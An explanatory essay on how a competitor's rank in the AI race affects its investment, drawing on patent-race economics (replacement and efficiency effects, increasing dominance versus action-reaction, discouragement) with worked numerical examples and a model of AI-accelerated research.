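# How a competitor's rank in the AI race changes what it invests

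## How rank enters an investment decision

An AI race is a competition among companies, or among states, to build more capable AI systems than their rivals. The leader is the competitor that is ahead, and its best model marks the frontier. A laggard is a competitor that is behind. The gap is the distance between them, which people measure in months, points on a test or steps of research. When the gap is at or near zero, the race is level, or "neck and neck" as economists say. A laggard catches up when it closes the gap and leapfrogs the leader if it moves ahead.

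Economists have studied races of this kind since about 1980, mostly with patents in mind, and much of their work examines whether a competitor's position changes how much it spends. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, called this the Avis Question, after the car-rental firm that advertised itself as number two and promised to try harder. He pointed out that intuition suggests several incompatible answers. The laggard might lose heart and slow down, the leader might grow smug and slow down, or the lead might make no difference. He asked the same question about wars, arms races, election campaigns and the pecking orders of birds.

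### What competitors invest, and how they learn their rank

AI companies invest mainly in computing power, staff and training runs. Computing power means chips and the data centres that house them, which a company has to order or rent well before it can use them. Staff means mainly a few experienced researchers, whom rivals bid against each other to hire. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. It is costly even for a company that already owns the chips, because they could have served paying customers instead. A company recovers little of this money if a rival reaches the same goal first.

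A state invests by subsidising chip factories and power plants, building public computing centres, funding research, and buying AI systems for its armed forces and government offices. It can also spend on slowing its rival, such as by policing chip exports. Its reward is only partly money. In his work on arms races, Rasmusen treated a state's lead as its likelihood of winning a war that may never happen, and the payoff as the influence that likelihood brings.

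Both learn their rank largely from public league tables, of which the two main kinds are based on tests and on users' votes. The index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models, combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On the website Arena, users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them and vote for the one they prefer. The two kinds of table can rank models differently. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found that OpenAI's models did better in standardised tests than in human preferences.

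A state can find its own position in the same tables by looking for its national companies. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's weekly results, put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, in 22nd place in the week to 22 November 2026, 39 points below the top score of 1,527. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth that week, well within the margin of error, so a company can easily believe it is slightly ahead when it is slightly behind. Companies know some things that the tables leave out, such as the quality of their own unfinished models and which customers they are losing, but they know much less about what rivals have in training.

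### A worked example

A competitor deciding whether to spend compares the cost of the effort with how much more it will earn if the effort succeeds than if it fails. What it will earn if the effort fails depends on what its rival does in the meantime, so a leader may spend heavily just to keep its position.

Suppose a leader earns 8 a year and a laggard 2, while level firms earn only 4 each because they undercut one another's prices. An innovation then comes within reach. If the leader gets it, its income rises to 10 and the laggard still earns 2. If the laggard gets it, a large innovation carries it past the leader and the two swap incomes, while a small one only lets it draw level, so each earns 4.

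| What happens | Leader earns | Laggard earns | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody innovates | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The leader extends its lead | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The laggard draws level | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The laggard overtakes | 2 (as the new laggard) | 8 (as the new leader) | 10 |

If each firm assumes that its rival will not innovate, the leader expects an innovation to raise its profit from 8 to 10, a gain of 2. The laggard expects to gain 6 from a large innovation that lets it overtake the leader, or 2 from one that only draws it level. Each firm should keep spending as long as a slightly higher chance of success is worth more than it costs. An extra percentage point of probability is worth 0.06 when the gain is 6 and 0.02 when it is 2, so the laggard has three times as much reason as the leader to spend on a large innovation. A leader gains less from an innovation because the new profits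 replace profits it already earns, which is known as the replacement effect.

If one of the two is certain to get the innovation, and it goes to the higher bidder, the leader wins whether the innovation is large or small. The leader no longer compares 10 with 8, because losing the auction would give the innovation to the laggard. If the innovation is large, losing would leave the leader with 2 instead of 10, so it would pay up to 8, while the laggard, comparing 8 with 2, would pay up to 6. If the innovation is small, the leader compares 10 with 4 and would pay up to 6, while the laggard compares 4 with 2 and would pay up to 2.

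*Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers's Oxford doctoral thesis (1985), used the rule behind these figures. The leader's highest bid minus the laggard's highest bid equals the two firms' joint profit if the leader wins minus their joint profit if the laggard wins. Both differences are 2 for the large innovation (8 − 6 in bids, 12 − 10 in joint profit) and 4 for the small one (6 − 2 in bids, 12 − 8 in joint profit). A leader will therefore outbid a laggard for an innovation when the firms' joint profits are higher if the leader gets it, which is called the efficiency effect. Gilbert and Newbery's well-known result, that a monopolist will patent a technology first to keep a newcomer out, builds on this effect.

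Joint profits are not always higher when the leader wins, though. If level firms competed gently and earned 7 each, a laggard that drew level would bring the joint total to 14. The leader would then bid at most 3 and the laggard 5. Vickers worked out when the laggard has the stronger incentive, using two firms with different production costs that bid for a technology better than either has. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the high-cost firm has the stronger incentive, provided that both the cost difference and the innovation are small. When they compete on price, the low-cost firm does, unless the innovation is so drastic that its winner takes the whole market, in which case the incentives are equal.

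AI developers compete on price. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI priced its GPT-6.2 Astra model 20% below the previous version, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google launched its model at half price. On Vickers's analysis, this price competition should strengthen the leader's incentive to invest. But the models also differ in what they do well, which gives a laggard some chance to earn money. The AI market therefore probably lies between his two cases.

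The example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the leader's progress does not reduce the laggard's income. If it cut that income from 2 to 0, the laggard would bid 8 for the large innovation, as much as the leader. The second concerns the rival's chance of innovating, which in real races falls between "no threat" and "certain threat". Let q be the chance that the laggard gets the large innovation if the leader does not. Without the innovation the leader can expect 2q + 8(1 − q), so having it is worth 2 + 6q to the leader, while it is still worth 6 to the laggard. The innovation is therefore worth more to the leader only when q is above two-thirds. The small innovation is worth 2 + 4q to the leader and 2 to the laggard, so it is worth more to the leader if there is any threat at all.

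The replacement effect dominates when the leader has little reason to expect a rival to succeed, and the efficiency effect grows relative to it as the rival's success becomes more likely. Reinganum's reply to Gilbert and Newbery relied on this kind of uncertainty. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* described a market in which each leader soon loses its place to a more inventive challenger.

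### Increasing dominance and action-reaction

The example covers only one innovation, but AI developers release several models a year, and winning one round changes the incentives in the next. *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations* (Vickers, 1986) names two ways an industry can develop under these conditions. One is increasing dominance, in which the leader invests more and its lead tends to grow, and the other is action-reaction, in which the laggard invests more and the lead tends to change hands.

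The model in his thesis has two firms and a fixed number of periods. Each period opens with an auction for a patent on a better technology than either firm has, and the winner becomes the technological leader, whatever its previous position. When bidding, each firm considers both its profit in the coming period and what its new position will be worth in all later auctions.

Vickers proved that the laggard wins every auction, a pattern called action-reaction, if the firms' joint profit in any period is higher when the weaker firm's costs are lower. If the weaker firm never earns anything, the leader wins every auction, which is called increasing dominance. Intuitively, a leader will fight harder to avoid second place if second place means earning nothing than if it is tolerable. Fierce competition for customers can therefore make an industry more lopsided over time. Vickers only conjectured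 which kinds of market competition meet each condition, and he showed that reversing the condition for action-reaction does not guarantee increasing dominance. Many industries may fit neither pattern.

His model also lets every winner leapfrog, which suits a breakthrough better than a routine improvement. Delbono (1989), in *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races*, extended it to innovations too small to carry the laggard past the leader, and studied when the lead grows and when the rival gradually catches up. The change appears to matter because, in the numbers above, the laggard's bid falls from 6 to 2 when it can only draw level, while the leader's falls only from 8 to 6.

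### Plans that depend on the state of the race

Each firm must guess what the other will do before choosing its own spending. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each competitor, where no competitor could do better by changing only its own plan. They usually also require that each plan still be worth following at every later point in the race, which excludes bluffs. In Rasmusen's example, a firm threatens to make a very great effort for the rest of the race if its rival makes any effort at all, but would not want to carry out the threat when the time came.

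Most of the models also restrict competitors to Markov strategies, which depend only on the present state of the race, such as the gap, and not on how that state arose. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), for example, two firms race for a prize, and each must complete research and then development. Each firm bases its spending only on its own stage and its rival's, not on who led last year or who broke a promise.

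Grossman and Shapiro solve the race backwards, working out what each firm will spend and what its position is worth when both have reached the second stage, then when only one has, and finally at the start. Each firm raises its effort until a slightly better chance of a breakthrough costs as much as it adds to the expected value of the firm's position. A firm that falls behind may quit because even its most profitable level of effort would not cover the fixed cost of staying in. Vickers's thesis contains an even simpler model in which only the gap between the firms matters, because the prize goes to whichever firm first gets a given number of stages ahead.

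Restricting competitors to Markov strategies gives the theory definite predictions. As Rasmusen explained, in a race without a final date competitors can threaten one another with long future punishments, and such threats can sustain almost any behaviour, so without the restriction the theory predicts nothing in particular. But the restriction also excludes truces, grudges and agreements that hold because each side fears retaliation, and these matter a lot when the competitors are states.

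Grossman and Shapiro also assume that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, though they concede that delays would be more realistic. In AI, the visible measure of progress is the ranking of released models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* put Anthropic first in November 2026 with a score of 65. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google third with 61, just behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Google led on Arena in the same month, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI first on a test that covers eleven fields, from chip design to law.

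The lead on the Artificial Analysis index changed twice in three weeks. Anthropic held it on 27 October with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, Google took it the next day, and Anthropic had it back by 17 November. No company can adjust its spending on data centres that quickly, so if rank affects large investments, it presumably does so through gaps that last, or that managers expect to last.

Rasmusen's own model shows how much an answer to the Avis Question can depend on details. The total reward is fixed, and each player is ahead, level or behind. With one period left, leader and laggard try equally hard, since what one would gain the other would lose. With two periods left the leader tries harder, because a laggard that draws level earns itself an expensive fight in the next period and a leader that holds on avoids one. Rasmusen extended this to longer races, but he abandoned the paper,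 and his draft notes that a lemma crucial to the extension has a flawed proof. He also warned that "merely to answer the Avis Question for a particular model is useless"; a model earns its keep by isolating one effect of rivalry. Theorists have isolated a number of such effects, and they support five views of what rank does to investment:

- Leaders pull away and laggards give up, because a lead makes further effort pay for the one and look wasted to the other.
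- Laggards try harder and leaders ease off, because the laggard has more to gain and the leader already enjoys most of what an innovation would bring.
- Rivals invest most when they are level, because a single step then decides who is ahead.
- Laggards overtake by gambling or by changing technology, so that what matters is the kind of project they choose more than the amount they spend.
- A leader facing a shared danger may slow down, because an accident with powerful AI would harm it too and its lead gives it time to spare.

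## The view that leaders pull away and laggards give up

The case for increasing dominance began with monopolies. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Gilbert and Newbery (1982) asked why a monopolist can stay alone in its market even when newcomers are free to invent a competing product. Their answer was the efficiency effect, which means that the monopolist would lose more from competition than the newcomer would gain. If the monopoly is worth 10 and competition would leave each firm worth 3, the newcomer would bid up to 3 for the new product's patent and the monopolist up to 7. In a real race, the monopolist would patent the product just before the newcomer could profitably do so. It need not use the invention, because keeping the newcomer out is worth the price.

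Vickers showed that blocking entry quickly becomes expensive when any one of several patents would let the newcomer in, because the monopolist has to buy them all. At 3 each, it can afford two, since 6 is less than 7, but not three. When he assumed that the firms would compete by choosing how much to produce, with a straight-line demand curve, the monopolist could afford to buy only one patent. It could buy more if competition after entry would be fiercer, because a newcomer that expects low profits bids little. Salant (1982), in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery*, argued that the monopolist has no more reason to acquire the newcomer's patent than the newcomer has to acquire the monopolist's.

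There are many ways to build a capable AI model and no patent covers them all, so an AI leader could hardly keep rivals out by patenting. To keep them out, it would have to be so far ahead that they stopped trying.

### How a tiny lead can end a race

In some races, almost any lead is enough to make the laggard give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with two firms that pay the same fixed cost for every month of research. The more months of research a firm has done, the more likely it is to make the discovery in a given month. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and the prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both firms to carry on to the end.

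The laggard drops out at once, however small the lead. Suppose both firms stay in for a while. As they gain experience, each gets closer to the point where it would at least break even by carrying on, whatever its rival did. The leader reaches that point first and then never quits, so the laggard would lose money by staying and has to leave. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the leader has no reason to give way and the laggard has no reason to spend anything. The laggard drops out even if its chance of making the discovery was nearly as good as the leader's, because a firm that starts later and works at the same pace never has more experience than its rival and so can never become the favourite.

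Competition returns once a laggard can get ahead, for example when the research is split into stages. Suppose the firms first need a basic idea and then a working design. A lucky laggard can find the idea first, which makes it the favourite and may drive out the firm that started earlier. Depending on the costs and the prize, the laggard may quit at the start, compete for a limited time, or stay in until the leader finds the idea.

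Delays in observing rivals have a similar effect. In another of their models, a firm can take no steps, one step or two in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm learns what its rival did only after the period ends, so a laggard one step behind can take two steps and draw level before the leader can react.

Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance. The leader would rather take one step because it costs less, but if it always did so, the laggard would take two and tie. If the leader always took two, the laggard would give up and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the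 leader takes one step 40% of the time and the laggard gives up 76% of the time.

In this model, a laggard that is two steps behind always quits. A bigger prize doesn't change this, although it makes firms that are level compete for longer. Faster observation helps the leader. If the firms could see each other's progress twice as often, a laggard would have to be within half a step to stay in, and as the delay approaches zero, so does the largest gap at which a laggard will compete. AI developers know little about the models their rivals have in training, so an AI laggard can still catch up with the leader unexpectedly. The results also require a prize that can support only one firm, and it is unclear whether AI is such a prize, because several developers already earn money from it.

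Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that in a race without luck, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. But the firm that starts closest to the finish doesn't always win, because the outcome also depends on how highly each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A laggard that is good enough at research can deter its rival. Vickers's thesis adds that a firm has an advantage if it only needs to stop its rival from winning, as a monopolist might. Such a firm can deter a rival that is closer to the finish, is more efficient and values the prize more.

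### Races in which luck matters

Laggards often keep going in practice, and theorists could explain this better once their models included luck and let firms choose how hard to work. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), working harder makes a firm likely to complete its next step sooner but doesn't guarantee it. They found that the leader works harder than the laggard and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Zizzo later tested this prediction in the laboratory.

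In Vickers's earlier race, a firm wins by getting a set number of steps ahead. The firms make the following efforts, on a scale where 100 is each firm's effort when the race is level.

| Gap | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Chance that the leader takes the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 step | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 steps | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 3 steps | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

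Both firms eventually reduce their effort as the gap widens, but the laggard does so faster. A leader two steps ahead puts in only half the effort it would in a level race and is still likely to pull further away. This makes it hard to tell from a leader's spending alone whether its lead is safe.

Vickers conceded that few real races end when one side gets a set distance ahead, so he also analyzed a race to a fixed finishing line. When the leader has one stage left and the laggard has two, the leader works about 50% harder than the laggard and wins about 80% of the time. If the laggard then catches up, the leader raises its effort by about three-quarters and the laggard more than doubles its own. The leader's effort also depends on how far behind the laggard is. With one stage left, the leader works less than half as hard against a laggard with three stages to go as against one with two.

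Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in their model of a race with a research stage followed by a development stage. The leader always spends more than the laggard, and both spend more if the laggard catches up, because the leader then has more to lose and the laggard has more to win. The effect of first taking the lead is less clear. The new leader has a reason to speed up because it is closer to the prize, but it can also relax because its rival may slow down or quit. In most of their simulations in which the laggard stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The laggard never sped up in those simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro constructed a special case in which it would.

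They also found that a laggard is most likely to quit when fixed costs are high or the prize is small. AI has high fixed costs, because a developer needs an enormous amount of computing power to train a competitive model at all, but the prize may be larger than in any earlier race. I therefore expect weaker laggards to leave the frontier and well-funded ones to stay for a long time.

### The discouragement effect in numbers

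A laggard slows down because catching up is worth less than it seems. Suppose the prize is 100, and the leader needs one more win while the laggard needs two. If the laggard wins the next round, the two are level and a final round decides the race. Each then has an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth 50, but each expects to spend 30 on effort, so being level is worth only 20.

The laggard gets 20 if it wins the next round and nothing if it loses, so the round is worth 20 to it. The leader gets 100 if it wins and 20 if it loses, so the round is worth 80 to it. The leader therefore has four times as much incentive to invest, even though it is only one win ahead.

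This difference comes entirely from the cost of the final round. If each side expects to spend *e* in that round, being level is worth 50 − *e*. Winning the next round is then worth 50 − *e* to the laggard and 50 + *e* to the leader. If the final round cost nothing, winning the next round would be worth 50 to both. If each side expected to spend 50 on the final round, the laggard would gain nothing by drawing level and would give up. A laggard's willingness to invest therefore depends on how much it expects to spend once level, as well as on how far behind it is.

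In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) compared two rules for deciding who wins a round. If the side that makes the greater effort always wins, level rivals together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, so the laggard stops trying as soon as it is one win behind. If effort works like buying lottery tickets and the prize is worth 100, level rivals each spend 25 in the final round. This makes the round before it worth 75 to the leader and 25 to the laggard. The leader spends about 14 in that round and the laggard about 5, which gives the laggard a one in four chance of drawing level. A small gap therefore discourages the laggard less when luck plays a larger part in each round.

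Konrad also noted that discouragement later in a race can make competition more intense at the start. If laggards will give up, whoever gets ahead first has nearly won, so rivals who are level will spend heavily to take the lead. An early burst of spending by AI companies is consistent with this view, and might even suggest that they expect the first clear lead to last.

### Joint profits and the direction of the gap

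Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) combined these forces in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, which models two firms whose positions shift with luck and effort. The gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their joint payoff, which is their combined profit from customers minus their combined spending on the race. This extends the efficiency effect from a single auction to a long rivalry. A wide gap often brings a higher joint payoff, because the leader can charge more and the firms may compete less. If the joint payoff would be higher with the firms level, the gap should tend to close.

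In simulations, they also found an exception in which the laggard works harder than the leader, even though every other effect favours the leader. The firms' effort affects where the gap between them is heading, which in turn affects how much effort is worthwhile, and the two can reinforce each other enough to outweigh the other effects.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a lead can grow even when the firms' combined profits are fixed. In its model, budgets are also fixed, and firms choose only between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so a laggard cannot gain on the leader by copying it. If one path is slightly better and the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard picks the worse path more often than the leader does and, on average, falls further behind.

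### What keeps a laggard in the race

A laggard is less discouraged if it can earn something along the way. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, studied a race in which the greater effort wins each round, and added a prize for each round won. A laggard may give up completely without these prizes, but with them it keeps competing even when far behind, and sometimes catches up. AI developers have prizes of this kind, because a good model brings in customers even if its maker never reaches the frontier.

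The discouragement effect also depends on whether early wins count forever. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, traced much of the effect to contests in which only the number of wins matters, not their order. A leader in such a contest can keep building on its early wins. If the winner instead needs several wins in a row, like a tennis player at deuce, a single loss erases the leader's progress, so the laggard has good reason to continue. They proved that when the required run is very long, the rivals' combined effort comes close to the full value of the prize. Both sides also keep trying when random events can reset the race to its starting point.

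For AI, perhaps the most important condition in the theory is that early wins keep their value. They should if progress comes from accumulating data, chips and experience. But if new methods regularly make old advantages worthless, a laggard has much less reason to give up.

### When the leader's AI does the research

In most of these models, the leader pulls away because it has more reason to spend. A newer argument, specific to AI, applies even if the leader and the laggard spend the same. The company with the best models can use them in its own research to build better models, which then do better research. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicted that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario based on the same mechanism, in which a fictional American company uses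 its models to speed up its research and its Chinese rival steals one of them to try to keep up.

A simple equation captures the idea:

growth in *A* per week = *k* × *A*^*β*

Here *A* is how capable a company's AI is at research, *k* reflects the company's chips and staff, and *β* measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. If *β* is zero, the models contribute nothing to progress and the leader stays ahead by a constant amount. If *β* is one, both companies grow by the same percentage each week and the leader stays ahead by a constant ratio. If *β* is above one, the percentage growth rate rises with capability and the ratio widens.

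Suppose *β* is 1.5, *k* is 0.02 and the leader starts with *A* equal to 1. The laggard has the same resources and follows the same path ten weeks later. At the start, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as the laggard. After 50 weeks it is 1.4 times as capable, after 90 weeks 4 times, and after 99 weeks 121 times. The equation gives infinite capability in week 100, so something would have to slow real growth before then.

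The laggard is ten weeks behind throughout this example. AI-led research does not by itself lengthen a lead in time, but it can make each week of the lead worth far more. The lead in weeks grows only if the leader has a higher *k*, and the older theory is relevant again here. If investors decide that a laggard can't win and stop paying for its chips, its *k* falls and it drops further behind in time.

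Much therefore depends on whether *β* is above one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how much AI software has improved for a given increase in research effort. They concluded that progress would probably accelerate if AI did all the research, which corresponds to a *β* above one. But they extrapolated from a period when people did nearly all the research.

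AI had begun to take over some of that work by early 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it surveyed 16 of its staff for the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. None thought that better tools could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so these answers probably understate what AI contributes now.

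Doubling the output of individual researchers doesn't necessarily double a company's progress, because other parts of the process may hold it back. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one of the computations used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the work therefore makes research twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The work that stays slow is likely to include large experiments, which need scarce chips however clever the researchers are.

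Davidson replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better researchers can get more out of the same chips. They can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and write more efficient code. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI developers to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. One of their estimates suggested that it can do so quite easily, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that it hardly can at all. I don't think the existing data can settle this, though the second estimate seems closer to the problem a frontier company faces.

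If chips are the bottleneck, the company with the most chips may pull away, even if its models are slightly worse. A leader that sells access to its best model lets rivals use it for their own research, which may help explain why leads in AI have usually lasted months rather than years. Only the models it keeps to itself give it an exclusive research advantage, but holding back its best models for long would lose it some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

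## The view that laggards try harder and leaders ease off

The case for action-reaction starts with the replacement effect, which goes back to Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow compared what a monopolist gains from a cheaper way of making a product with what an inventor gains by licensing the method to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains less because its new profits replace profits it was already earning.

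Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of 400. Competitive firms charge 60, sell 40 units and make no profit.

| New cost per unit | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 225 (625 − 400) | 400 (a royalty of 10 on 40 units) |
| 10 | 1,625 (2,025 − 400) | 2,025 (the full monopoly profit) |

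When the new cost is 50, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most 10, because firms can go back to the old method. When the new cost is 10, even a monopolist would charge only 55, which is less than the old cost, so the old method no longer limits the price. Economists call such an innovation drastic. Arrow proved that in both cases the inventor gains more than the monopolist would. The difference between the two gains is largest for drastic innovations, where it equals the monopolist's old profit, but their ratio is largest for very small innovations.

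In Arrow's model, nobody else can enter the monopolist's market or invent anything for it. Arrow regarded a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition. An AI leader faces such challengers, so his result alone gives little reason to expect it to ease off. The replacement effect is also less clear for new products than for cheaper production methods. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) explains that a monopolist can sometimes sell the old and new products side by side to different customers and earn more from the new one than a newcomer could. AI developers do something similar when they sell cheap and expensive models together.

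### When nobody knows who will succeed

Gilbert and Newbery's result relies on an auction in which the firm that spends the most is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, defended the opposite conclusion, which she had reached a year earlier by making the date of success uncertain. In her model, more research makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the monopolist keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds. If it does less research, it can expect those profits to last longer. A newcomer has no such profits to prolong, so it invests more and wins more than half the time.

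Suppose a monopolist and a newcomer are competing to make a drastic innovation, worth 100 to the firm that makes it first and nothing to the other. The monopolist earns 4 a year until then, and the interest rate is 5%. A 10% chance of success per year costs a firm 5 a year in research, and doubling the chance quadruples the cost. In equilibrium, the monopolist spends about 1.5 a year for a 5.5% chance, and the newcomer spends 2.7 for a 7.4% chance. The monopolist spends less because its position is already worth 45, so success would add only 55, compared with 74 for the newcomer, whose position is worth 26.

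This difference is much smaller in a fast race. If research cost a fifth as much, the firms would expect a discovery within about a year and a half, and the monopolist would have few old profits left to protect. The newcomer would then spend only 15% more than the monopolist, instead of almost 80% more. AI developers release new models every few months, so a leader cannot expect to prolong its current profits by much if it slows down.

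Reinganum's result also depends on the size of the innovation. It holds for drastic innovations and some that fall just short. When the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the monopolist has more to lose from sharing the market, and Gilbert found plausible examples in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. Most new AI models are probably not drastic innovations, because customers keep paying for rival models after each release. Reinganum's argument therefore applies better to a breakthrough that would make existing models worthless than to a typical release.

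Reinganum later modelled a series of drastic innovations in which the firm on top invests less than each of its challengers. But Rasmusen pointed out that this firm is "just an incumbent, not a leader", because it has no head start on the next discovery. An AI leader usually has such a head start.

Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* found that the replacement effect can vanish even without a head start. It assumes that anyone can enter the race and that the monopolist can commit to a research budget before the others choose theirs. Newcomers then enter until one more would only break even. If the monopolist did less research, newcomers would do more, and its old profits would end at about the same time. The monopolist therefore gains nothing by waiting and invests more than any newcomer. AI leaders can commit to spending to some extent by ordering data centres years in advance, but the cost of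 training a frontier model keeps most newcomers out.

### When a leader can live off its knowledge

*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) presents a model in which a head start in knowledge often leads the leader to work less hard. One of its examples is the race to sequence the human genome. The private company Celera started as the underdog when it challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, but it had a draft by 2000. However, the public project sped up rather than easing off, and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

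In the model, two firms compete to make one discovery. Each has a success rate, *h*, which is its chance of making the discovery per unit of time, provided that nobody has made it yet:

*h* = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*

Here *u* is the firm's current research effort, and *z* is the stock of knowledge it has built up from past effort. *λ* measures how much current effort raises the success rate, and *γ* measures how much accumulated knowledge raises it. Each unit of knowledge adds less to the success rate than the one before if *ψ* is below one, the same amount if *ψ* is one, and more if *ψ* is above one.

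Knowledge also decays, for example when experienced staff leave:

change in *z* per year = *u* − *δz*

*δ* is the yearly rate at which a competitor's stock decays. The leader loses more each year because its stock is larger. If *δ* is 0.2, a leader with a stock of 0.6 loses 0.12 a year, and a laggard with a stock of 0.2 loses 0.04. If each adds 0.1 through new research, the leader falls to 0.58 and the laggard rises to 0.26.

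A firm has two reasons to spend on research. It might make the discovery immediately, and if it doesn't, it will have more knowledge for later. When *ψ* is one or less, both reasons weaken as the firm's stock of knowledge grows. The firm already has a good chance of winning, so an immediate discovery adds less to the value of its position, and more knowledge raises its chances by less. A leader can therefore spend less on research and rely more on the knowledge it already has.

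The equations have no exact solution in general, so Doraszelski solved them numerically. He tried 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with *ψ* equal to one and half with *ψ* equal to two, and set aside a few per cent because of numerical problems. His results are therefore patterns across many computed cases and not theorems:

- If knowledge does not help at all (*γ* = 0), leader and laggard invest the same amount.
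- If the returns to knowledge are constant (*ψ* = 1), the laggard always invests more than the leader, and the gap in knowledge closes. A separate example with diminishing returns (*ψ* = ½) gave the same pattern.
- If the returns are increasing (*ψ* = 2), the laggard invests more at every gap in only 13% of cases. More often, it invests more only after building up a large enough stock of its own. The gap in knowledge nevertheless closes from every starting point in 68% of cases, partly because of decay.

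A leader that is far ahead may relax so much that its stock of knowledge shrinks, then resume research when the laggard gets closer. It loses little by doing this. In one simulation with constant returns, the leader began with 1.5 times the stock that both firms eventually settle at, and the laggard began with nothing. The laggard worked harder throughout but won only 28% of the time. Its knowledge caught up with the leader's but never passed it, so it needed luck to make the discovery first.

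Whether these results apply to AI depends largely on the returns to knowledge. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, knowledge may have increasing returns, and a laggard with little knowledge would then probably invest less than the leader.

The result also depends on how effort and knowledge combine in the success rate. Doraszelski added their contributions together, so a firm with enough knowledge can make the discovery without further research. He acknowledged that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, the leader would have more reason to invest, and the race would move towards increasing dominance. AI seems closer to this second case, since even the best researchers cannot produce a frontier model without paying for a new training run.

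Doraszelski also found that if the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm would rather wait for the other to pay for the research, and both invest too little. AI laggards can copy to some extent through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laggard that expects to copy the leader cheaply may spend less on its own research while staying close behind.

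A large market share can slow a leader down further. *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2017) combines a stock of research knowledge with investment in production capacity, and finds that the firm with the larger share of the existing market is less likely to innovate first. An AI company with many customers may have less reason to hurry than a rival with equally good research and fewer customers.

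### Calculated and organisational complacency

All of these leaders ease off because they have correctly calculated that more effort would not be worthwhile. A leader may also ease off when more effort would be worthwhile, because of how it makes decisions. Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of this kind of complacency.

Bower and Christensen (1995) argued that a company's customers have great power over what it invests in. Before managers approve a project, they ask whether their customers want it, how big the market will be and whether the investment will make money. These are sensible questions, but they can lead a company to reject a technology that its current customers have no use for yet.

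Christensen and Bower (1996) developed the argument in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, a study of disk-drive makers. Leading firms gave staff and money to projects for powerful customers and neglected projects for customers who did not yet exist. The neglected technologies were simpler and at first useful only in new markets. They explained that because technology can improve faster than customers' needs grow, these products later became good enough for the main market and helped newcomers defeat the leaders.

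Pay and promotion can have a similar effect. In NYU Stern's *Big Firms and Innovation*, the management scholar J.P. Eggers argues that if a company rewards incremental and radical successes equally, its staff will choose incremental work because it is more likely to succeed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* reports that Eggers and his colleague Aseem Kaul found that thriving companies have little incentive to change, even when they are well placed to succeed. Companies that had failed before were the ones that tried radical innovation, but often without success, so a laggard may try harder and still not catch up.

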